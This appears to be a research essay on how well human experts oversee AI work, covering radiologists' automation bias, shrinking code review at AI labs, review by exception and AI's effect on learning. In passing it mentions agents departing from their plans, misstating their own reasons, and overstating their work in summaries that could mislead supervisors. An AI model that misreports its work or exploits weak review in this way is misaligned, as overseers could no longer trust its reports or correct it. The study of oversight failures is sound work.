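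Experts who barely look can lose most of the benefit of their expertise. Radiologists in the flash experiments had a d′ of about 1 after a glimpse of a chest X-ray, compared with 2.5 when they could look freely. An expert who keeps false alarms at 5% would catch about 80% of errors at a d′ of 2.5, but only about 26% at a d′ of 1. Taib and colleagues' readers did more than glance, since they still spent about 25 seconds on mammograms without any marks.

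AI can also help readers focus on the right areas. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 breast-screening radiologists read mammograms with and without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. RSNA (2025), the radiological society whose journal published the study, reports that they detected cancer more accurately with AI and focused more on suspicious areas. This is compatible with Taib and colleagues' result, because a reader who spends more time on marked areas will do better when the marks are right but worse on unmarked tumours.

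Taib and colleagues included far more missed cancers than a clinic would see, and their readers had little experience of working with AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who worries more that people with long experience of a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update to the AI or the mammography machine. These experiments also test experts only while they use AI, so they don't show whether experts get worse at working without it, as one colonoscopy study suggests.

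### Errors that hardly ever occur

People miss rare things partly because they are rare, even when no machine is involved. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues varied how often a search task contained its target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

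Breast cancer screening is an extreme case. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North America at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. If the rate is four and an AI system marks nine out of ten cancers, a radiologist will see an unmarked cancer about once in 2,500 mammograms.

When targets are rare, the main change is in people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity raised the criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. That is a very large shift, but small studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell targets from non-targets, didn't change reliably. Professionals shifted their criterion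 about as much as novices, as far as the data could show.

A simple calculation shows why anyone might do this. Someone who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should object when an output's impression of wrongness exceeds

cut-off = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong. When half are wrong, the second term is zero and the cut-off lies midway between the two bell curves. As errors become rarer, the cut-off rises. The table applies both cut-offs to 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, for an overseer with a d′ of 2.5.

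| Best cut-off if | Errors caught, of 20 | Good outputs wrongly flagged, of 980 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the outputs are wrong | about 18 | about 104 | about 89% |
| 2% of the outputs are wrong | about 8 | about 2 | about 98.5% |

The overseer in the second row makes far fewer mistakes in total but misses most of the machine's errors. This would be sensible if a missed error did no more harm than a false alarm. In this example, if a missed error does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off in the first row is best. So an organisation that rewards its reviewers for overall accuracy encourages them to let rare errors through.

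Prompt feedback, which Kahneman and Klein thought people need to develop sound intuitions, can make the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found bigger shifts in experiments where people were told after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn not to expect a target.

Without feedback, people sometimes shift in the opposite direction. In experiments where they sort items one at a time, they start to count milder examples as members of a category when clear ones become rare. An overseer who never learns the outcome of a review might likewise start to object to trivial faults. But this reversal hasn't happened reliably in search tasks, where withholding feedback mostly weakens the usual shift.

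Researchers have found this shift in criterion hard to reduce, although it should be easier to correct than lost sensitivity because the expert can still tell good outputs from bad ones. The shift can also combine with complacency. People who rarely find errors may stop searching early and miss evidence that would have met even a high standard.

### Warnings, explanations and training

The obvious response is to teach experts that AI systems make mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious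 errors into three of the six recommendations.

The physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, averaged over six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

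The physicians in the trial showed automation bias despite having taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced their bias. Parasuraman and Manzey drew a stronger conclusion from earlier research, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

Explanations from the AI system may not help much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians received systematically biased predictions. Their accuracy was 61.7% with the predictions alone and 63.9% when the system also explained them, a difference that could be due to chance.

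Experts did somewhat better in a study where they had to commit to their own answers first. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score teaching videos and then showed them an AI system's scores and reasons. They told the raters that the system could be wrong and that they should verify its scores instead of copying them, but didn't say that they had altered some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

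The raters tended to disagree more with the altered scores. For a random pair of one altered and one unaltered score, the one they agreed with less would be the altered one about 77% of the time (a d′ of about 1). On the unaltered scores, the AI's comments also made the raters' own scoring slightly more accurate. The raters did better than the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, but their test was easier. Dong and colleagues had removed any error that a rater couldn't verify from the video. Every rater had also watched and scored the video before seeing the AI's version, which few organisations would want their experts to do once they had adopted AI.

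### Better screening with weaker checks

Despite the experiments with planted errors, larger trials in ordinary screening suggest that doctors should not stop using AI. In MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial described earlier, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, with no sign that more cancers were being missed and appearing before the next screening.

Sánchez adds that the AI-supported programme caught 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or before the next one, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening. Both cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's programme, but *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of those in the AI group had a single reader.

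Screening programmes elsewhere have had similar results outside randomised trials. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after the national programme introduced AI, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. At a British screening centre, routine screening found 106 cancers among 10,889 women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that AI support led to the diagnosis of 11 more.

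These gains can occur even if radiologists become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose a group of women has 100 cancers and a radiologist working alone finds 70 of them. An AI system marks 80 of the 100. With its help, the radiologist confirms 90% of the marked cancers but finds only 40% of the unmarked ones.

| | 80 cancers the AI marks | 20 cancers the AI misses | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
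| Radiologist alone finds | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Radiologist with AI finds | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The team finds ten more cancers, while the radiologist catches six fewer of the AI's misses. In general, if the AI marks a share m of the cancers, and the radiologist finds a share a of the marked ones and u of the unmarked ones, then

share found by the team = m × a + (1 − m) × u

With these numbers, the team does better than the radiologist alone as long as the AI marks more than 60% of the cancers. If a faulty update cut that to 50% and the radiologist kept trusting the AI as before, the team would find only 65 cancers, fewer than the 70 the radiologist would have found alone. Human checking is supposed to protect patients in this situation, but a programme could have excellent results for years without anyone noticing that this protection had weakened.

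The MASAI results are therefore good evidence for using AI in screening, at least with a system and staff like those in the trial. They are much weaker evidence that radiologists oversee the AI effectively. Judging that requires u, the share of the AI's misses that radiologists find, which a programme's total detection rate doesn't measure.

Across many kinds of task, people working with AI have usually done better than people alone, but not as well as the better of the person and the AI system working separately. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and found that the combination did about 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than the better of the two. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, such as diagnosing a disease or spotting a fake review. Combining the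 two tended to improve results when people were better alone, and to lower them when the AI system was.

The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and current ones outperform people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, overseers will more often lower average accuracy, because they will overrule more right answers than wrong ones. An organisation that looks only at averages would have a reason to remove the overseers. That could be the right decision for a task where each error does little harm and errors are independent of each other. Removing them is riskier where one fault can affect thousands of cases at once, since an average from a period when the system worked well doesn't include the harm such a fault would do. But keeping experts reduces that risk only if they would notice the fault, and the experiments with planted errors give little reason to assume they would.

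## Human review in AI laboratories

Unlike the radiologists in the automation experiments, who looked at every mammogram, expert programmers and researchers at the companies that build the leading AI systems supervise more work than they can look at. Some say they have stopped reading most of it.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. An earlier Anthropic report, *When AI builds itself*, put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google said earlier in 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code and that human developers review the code afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

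The amount of code has grown too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the October filing, the code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Lines of code overstate how much useful work gets done, as Anthropic acknowledges, but they are a fair guide to how much there is to read. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would, at the same speed, need four hours to read eight times as much and more than 22 hours to read 45 times as much.

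Anthropic also estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026. The term comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI, on which an AI system leads a task if it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that this does not require the person to understand the work. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to fix a training run that keeps crashing, reject the first fix because the run still crashes, and approve the second because the crashes stop. The researcher has supervised, corrected and approved without learning what was wrong or what the fix changed. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the researcher has causal power but little epistemic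 access.

Google describes a smaller role for AI. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Decrypt reported that Google estimated about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But people can steer an agent without reading its code, as the researcher with the crashing run did.

How closely a person should review an AI's work also depends on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

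### What researchers say they understand

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. He added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff now have to ask one copy of a model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Bodkin and colleagues quote both researchers.

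An employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another had not written any code for about five months. Anthropic notes that these are individual views from May 2026, not company positions.

This testimony comes from a handful of people who weren't a random sample. Selsam was writing about risk, and Anthropic chose quotations to illustrate a report on automation. We can't tell from these accounts how common the experience is.

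People can also misjudge their own work. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated their output with Claude relative to what they would have produced without AI. The median estimate was four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a different staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

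Still, a researcher who says "I barely look at code" is describing a daily habit, which is easier to report accurately than productivity. It is harder to know whether these researchers have become less able to follow the code or just don't try. Selsam mentions both ability and will. The laboratories have published figures on how often people intervene in an agent's work, but Bodkin and colleagues found none that measure how well staff understand that work.

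### Shortcuts for checking an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, give a more detailed picture of how developers cope. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 people who regularly used coding agents at work, 13 of whom had been programming for at least seven years. These developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could touch, worked out a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

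- Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did. One developer checked the plan and the end result but said of the steps between, "I don't care what it does in between."
- Taking passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- Skimming summaries, lists of functions or diagrams made by the agent, and looking closely only if something seems odd.
- Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground. One developer shipped a feature in the programming language Go, which they hadn't known a month earlier.

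Developers like to check an agent's plan because it is much shorter than the code. But an agent can depart from its plan, and someone who reads only the plan won't notice. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't fully solve this. One participant estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time but still sounded very confident.

Tests are a better basis for trust if someone has checked them. One developer argued that if tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. This is right in principle, and Lean does something similar for a theorem that someone has stated correctly, but ordinary tests leave far more unchecked.

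The developer who used Go had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit", but added, "I'm not a judge of Go". A company that required a person to read all AI-written code would count this as a proper review.

Developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues would rely on that developer in meetings to know exactly how it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to check, not as laziness.

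Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents have also improved a lot since the summer of 2025. Developers who now give agents a day's work at a time probably need such shortcuts more, though each shortcut may fail less often.

### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of the same strain in open-source AI projects, whose records are public. A programmer proposes a change, others can comment on particular lines, and someone then merges the change into the code. The study covered 2,135 projects from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

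The main measure was the number of line comments human reviewers left per 1,000 lines changed, counting only merged changes that someone other than the author had reviewed. Changes counted as AI-assisted if a coding tool had left a trace, such as its signature. The table excludes accounts that merged very large numbers of changes.

| Merged changes | Reviewed by another person | Comments per 1,000 lines |
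|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about 77.5% | about 4.0 |
| 2026, no trace of AI | 78.5% (April) | about 1.8 (June) |
| 2026, trace of AI | 70.4% (April) | about 1.4 (June) |

People reviewed about the same share of ordinary changes as before, but made less than half as many comments per line. They reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes, though this may reflect a few busy projects, since the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors.

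Over the same period, the median regular contributor's submissions rose from about 6,300 lines per quarter to about 17,700, or 2.8 times as many. If comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier rate, each contributor's code would have received about 1.3 times as many comments as before (2.8 × 0.46). This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups of contributors, but it suggests that reviewers were working about as hard as before and spreading their attention over much more code.

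Review was much less common for the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and under 30% in 2026, although in projects active throughout the study the rate fell only to about 40%. These accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume and didn't examine the changes themselves, so some may be routine updates that need little review.

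Comments are an indirect measure of attention. A reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, and better code should attract fewer comments. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody normally reads. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the group with no trace of AI must contain some AI-written code, which could help explain why its comment rate fell too. The study has only one earlier quarter for comparison, so the rate may already have been falling before agents arrived. Companies may also review their private code quite differently. I would treat the result as a sign that reviewers are overstretched, not as a measurement of how much they understand.

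### Too much, too distant or too difficult

An expert may fail to follow an agent's work because there is too much to read, the expert wasn't closely involved while the agent did it, or the work is too hard to understand. More expertise would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

Domain expertise helps least with the volume of work to review. Experts read faster and know better where to look, but reading twice as fast only makes up for one doubling in the amount of code. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand.

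Developers can struggle with code they didn't write even when it is short and simple. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a change as small as a font size, because an agent had written the code. Another compared reading an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting. After each correction, developers felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something elsewhere.

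The experts in Gugerty and Olson's study were good at debugging because they understood the particular program better than the novices did. General expertise helps people reach that understanding faster, but they still have to spend time with the program. The Anthropic employee who had "no idea" may well know as much about machine learning as ever, but seems to lack knowledge of what the agents have been doing, which the employee would once have picked up by doing the work.

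If the work is too difficult for the reviewer, the obvious solution is to use someone with more expertise. An experienced Go programmer could have judged the feature that the other developer only thought looked right. But expertise no longer helps when the work is too difficult for everyone in the field. Laboratories then need methods such as debate or a check that doesn't depend on understanding the work.

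Such checks exist for some of this work. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026 it made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. An engineer might struggle to follow how Claude did it, but can easily time the new code and run the correctness checks, which people set in advance.

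AI systems are still well behind human researchers at other parts of the job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Experts should be able to understand work at that level if they read it. But Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", so a supervisor who reads only the agent's summary could be misled about work they could easily understand.

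### Reading only what the checks flag

Experts may not need to read most of the work. Under review by exception, automated checks examine everything and people look only at what the checks flag. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption. At step 3, people manage only by exception. Bodkin and colleagues quote his view that Anthropic "is on step 3 and pushing toward 4", the step at which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once.

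There is a good case for having an automated reviewer choose which code changes an engineer reads. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an engineer who skims all of them finds 8. If an automated reviewer flags 16 of the faulty changes and 49 good ones, the engineer has time to read these 65 properly and finds 90% of the faults among them, or about 14. About one in four flagged changes is faulty, compared with one in 50 overall, which should help the engineer stay attentive.

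Nobody looks at the other four faulty changes, so in the mammography team's formula, u (the share of the machine's misses that people catch) is zero. Review by exception still finds more faults than skimming if the automated reviewer flags more than about 44% of them. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code and shares its blind spots, it might flag only 8 of the 20 faulty changes. The engineer would then find about 7, fewer than by skimming.

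At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before anyone merges them. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so adding the reviewer helps. But the analysis covered only bugs that people had missed. To decide whether the reviewer can replace human reading, Anthropic would also need to know how often the reviewer would miss bugs that people catch.

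Managers have long approved work they hadn't read, but on a human team, somebody had usually written each part and could explain it when something broke. When agents write the code and other agents review it, there may be nobody who can explain it.

Review by exception seems adequate to me where failures show up quickly and people can undo them, as with many bugs on a website. It is much riskier for the code that trains the next model. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a flaw that carries over into a trained model may be impossible to detect, and fixing it means training the model again. A laboratory could estimate what its checks miss by having experts read a random sample of unflagged changes in full, provided the experts can still follow the code.

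## What AI assistance does to people still learning

People who can find faults in someone else's program usually learned to by writing and debugging their own. An AI assistant can now supply a working program before the learner has made any mistakes. The learner finishes the task but may not have practised finding faults, which an overseer needs to be able to do.

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, a lasting change that shows up later and without help. The two can move in opposite directions. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had some students read a short text repeatedly, while others read it and then practised recalling it from memory. Five minutes later the rereaders remembered 83% of the text and the others 71%. A week later the rereaders remembered 40% and the others 61%. The rereaders had been more confident that they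 would remember the text.

Recalling something seems to strengthen the memory more than seeing it again does. Mistakes can also help people learn. Manu Kapur (2014) found that students who tried to solve a new kind of mathematics problem before being taught the method understood it better afterwards than students who had the lesson first. Their attempts mostly failed, but they learned what made the problem hard. They still needed the lesson, because people who never get feedback can practise a mistake until it becomes a habit.

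When people practice with AI help, how well they perform can be an especially poor guide to how much they have learned. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a board-game experiment in which people who did better with an AI assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). This may be because weaker players relied on the assistant more. But when playing without AI, people who had used it rated their play as more successful than people who had never had it rated theirs, although they hadn't reliably played better. The economist David Autor calls this danger the "illusion of competence" in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*.

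### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to oversight. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and to write code that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half of them could use a chat assistant that saw their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. The rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

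The programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time (p = 0.01). If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time.

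The AI group gained little speed in exchange. They finished in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the group without AI, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The gain was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, all 26 people in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. This is probably because the programmers without AI had more errors to fix, typically three, compared with one for those with AI. Some errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, someone who forgets to make the program wait for an operation gets a warning, and has to learn how Trio schedules tasks to get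 rid of it. The quiz tested the same idea. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare question types, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment covered one library, Trio, in one session of about an hour, with a quiz straight after the tasks. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the method that did better on a test after five minutes did worse after a week, so an immediate quiz may not predict who will know Trio a month later. AI users might also catch up the next time they need the library. Shen and Tamkin asked everyone to work as fast as possible, which probably discouraged AI users from stopping to understand the code. The experiment used a chat assistant, though, and they expect agents, which need even less from the programmer, to harm learning more.

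Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The result is therefore also about experienced people learning something new, which programmers have to do throughout their careers.

### From delegation to explanation

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
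|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and used it | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

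People who delegated the whole task finished fastest, but those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer and scored much higher. They ran into many errors and fixed them without help. People who had the assistant do their debugging scored worst, even though they were also the slowest. Typing out the assistant's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as those who pasted it.

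The programmers chose how to use the AI, so the quiz results don't show whether it is harmless when people ask for explanations. Someone who is curious about Trio, or already understands similar libraries, will probably both ask better questions and do better on the quiz. Researchers would have to assign the patterns of use at random to find out what effect they have.

The scores could also simply reflect the normal spread within a group. The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, which is close to the average without AI. In a group with an average of 50% and a typical spread for this quiz (a standard deviation of about 23 points), the bottom and top halves by score would average about 32% and 68%. So AI could have lowered every user's score by 17 points, and the top half would still have matched the average of the group without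 AI. A fair comparison would be with the people in that group who would have asked the same kinds of question if they'd had AI, but nobody knows who they were.

### After the assistant is switched off

In the best-known school experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) worked with roughly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints but not answers, and others without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI during practice, then 17% worse on an exam taken without the chatbot.

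The guardrails removed most of the harm. But *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) notes that students who had the hints did much better during practice than those who had no AI, but not significantly better on the exam. Some of the ordinary chatbot's harm may also have come from bad answers, rather than from its willingness to give answers. It got many of the problems wrong, while teachers had supplied the hint version with correct solutions.

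*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with adults recruited online. Participants worked through a set of problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the correct answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems.

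| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved by those who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, repeated with a better design | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The second row gives the better estimate for fractions. In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but equally weak participants in the AI group could stay in by asking the AI for answers. When the researchers excluded people using a test given before the practice, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

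People who had used AI also skipped more problems, although in the repeated fractions experiment that difference could easily be due to chance. They had spent only 10 to 15 minutes on the whole task, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they may not have felt like doing fractions by hand after losing a convenient tool. The experiments are good evidence that people do worse immediately after AI help ends, but weaker evidence that they have learned less. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

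They also asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used it. People who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, people who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and people who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. People who never had AI solved 77%, 12 points less than those who said they hadn't used it, although hardly anyone in either group had used AI. AI can't explain that difference, so it must come mostly from differences in who ignores an assistant, or from chance in a group of only 37, though the groups' scores before practice had not differed significantly. The same problem affects the comparison between asking for hints and asking for answers, and the patterns in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

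Other experiments have found no loss or gain in people's skill without AI. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave business consultants ChatGPT and trained them to use it for data science tasks outside their skills. While they had ChatGPT, the consultants did better than colleagues without it, but there was no evidence afterwards that they had become better at answering technical questions on their own. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which helps people lift more only while they wear it.

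### When learners gain

Students can also learn more with AI, even with an ordinary chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use AI. All then took a test without AI, and nearly all returned about a week later for a longer test and a new essay, also without AI.

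Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a second test a week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. The later result is less certain, since a gap that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Contractor and Reyes estimate that about a fifth of the gap on the first test came from cheating, which was more common among the students with AI. Nobody cheated on the second test.

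The students mostly used ChatGPT to explain things. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. A small group, 9% of the AI users, had it do the work for them. Their first essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but that advantage had disappeared in the essays they wrote themselves a week later. These students had chosen to delegate, so again the comparison isn't a fair test of delegation.

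Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. Many experiments in this field test tutors that researchers designed for the purpose, and ordinary chatbots may do less well. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with an in-person physics class at Harvard in which students worked on problems together. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor took them through each problem step by step, using solutions the instructors had written. The tests came right after the lessons, so they measured early understanding, not retention.

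People can also learn from reading a good answer. Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters, some with an AI tool that would rewrite their drafts. A day later, those who had practised with AI wrote better letters without it than those who had practised alone, despite putting in less effort during practice. In a second experiment, people who only saw an AI-written example improved about as much as those who could use the tool. Cover letters are well suited to learning from examples because the features that make one effective are visible on the page, whereas a finished proof or program shows much less of the wrong turns its author had to avoid.

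Professional Go players have had superhuman play to study since 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried more new moves, and their new moves were better than earlier ones had been. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that play improved most early in the game, where players can prepare moves in advance, so some of the improvement may be memorisation. There was no comparison group of players without access to AI, but the timing makes AI the most likely cause.

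Go players have unusually good conditions for learning from AI. They can choose a move, see at once how the program rates it, and try to work out why. They then compete without the program, so if they have only copied its moves without understanding them, they won't know how to respond when an opponent does something unexpected. Kahneman and Klein thought people needed prompt feedback in a regular environment to develop sound intuitions, and Go players get something close to that. Most people learning at work don't get this kind of feedback, and they aren't tested without the AI.

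### Putting experts' knowledge into words

AI might also help learners by extracting what experts know but can't explain. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 320 examples of how novice and expert mathematics tutors had responded to children's mistakes, and had it describe how the experts seemed to choose their responses. The researchers then gave the resulting advice to people who had never tutored mathematics. Other novices received either steps that earlier researchers had drawn up from interviews with four expert teachers, or no advice.

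On a ten-point scale, responses by novices without advice scored an average of 0.84 points below the experts'. The gap was 0.43 points for novices given the experts' own account of their method, and it disappeared for those given the model's account. This supports the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell.

However, the model's advice beat the experts' account mainly by making responses more caring. It told novices to acknowledge the student's effort and end with encouragement. The responses were not reliably more useful for correcting the mistake. The scale may also have missed much of what experts know, since experts scored less than a point higher than people with no experience or advice. A language model scored the responses, although its method was checked against experienced tutors' ratings. The novices wrote their responses immediately after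 reading the advice, so the experiment shows that they could follow it but not whether they would remember it.

Advice like this could still help overseers. When a radiologist can't say why a scan looks wrong, a model may be able to infer part of the reason from enough of the radiologist's examples. But a student who knows the rule still has to learn to see what it refers to, and teaching radiologists' search strategies to novices has had disappointing results.

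### What the learner still has to do

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered people towards different ways of using the same AI tool, which avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves. The methods included withholding answers, suggesting a sequence of prompts and requiring students to take notes. In four of the six, steering people towards using AI to support their own work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. This is the best evidence that the way people use AI affects their learning.

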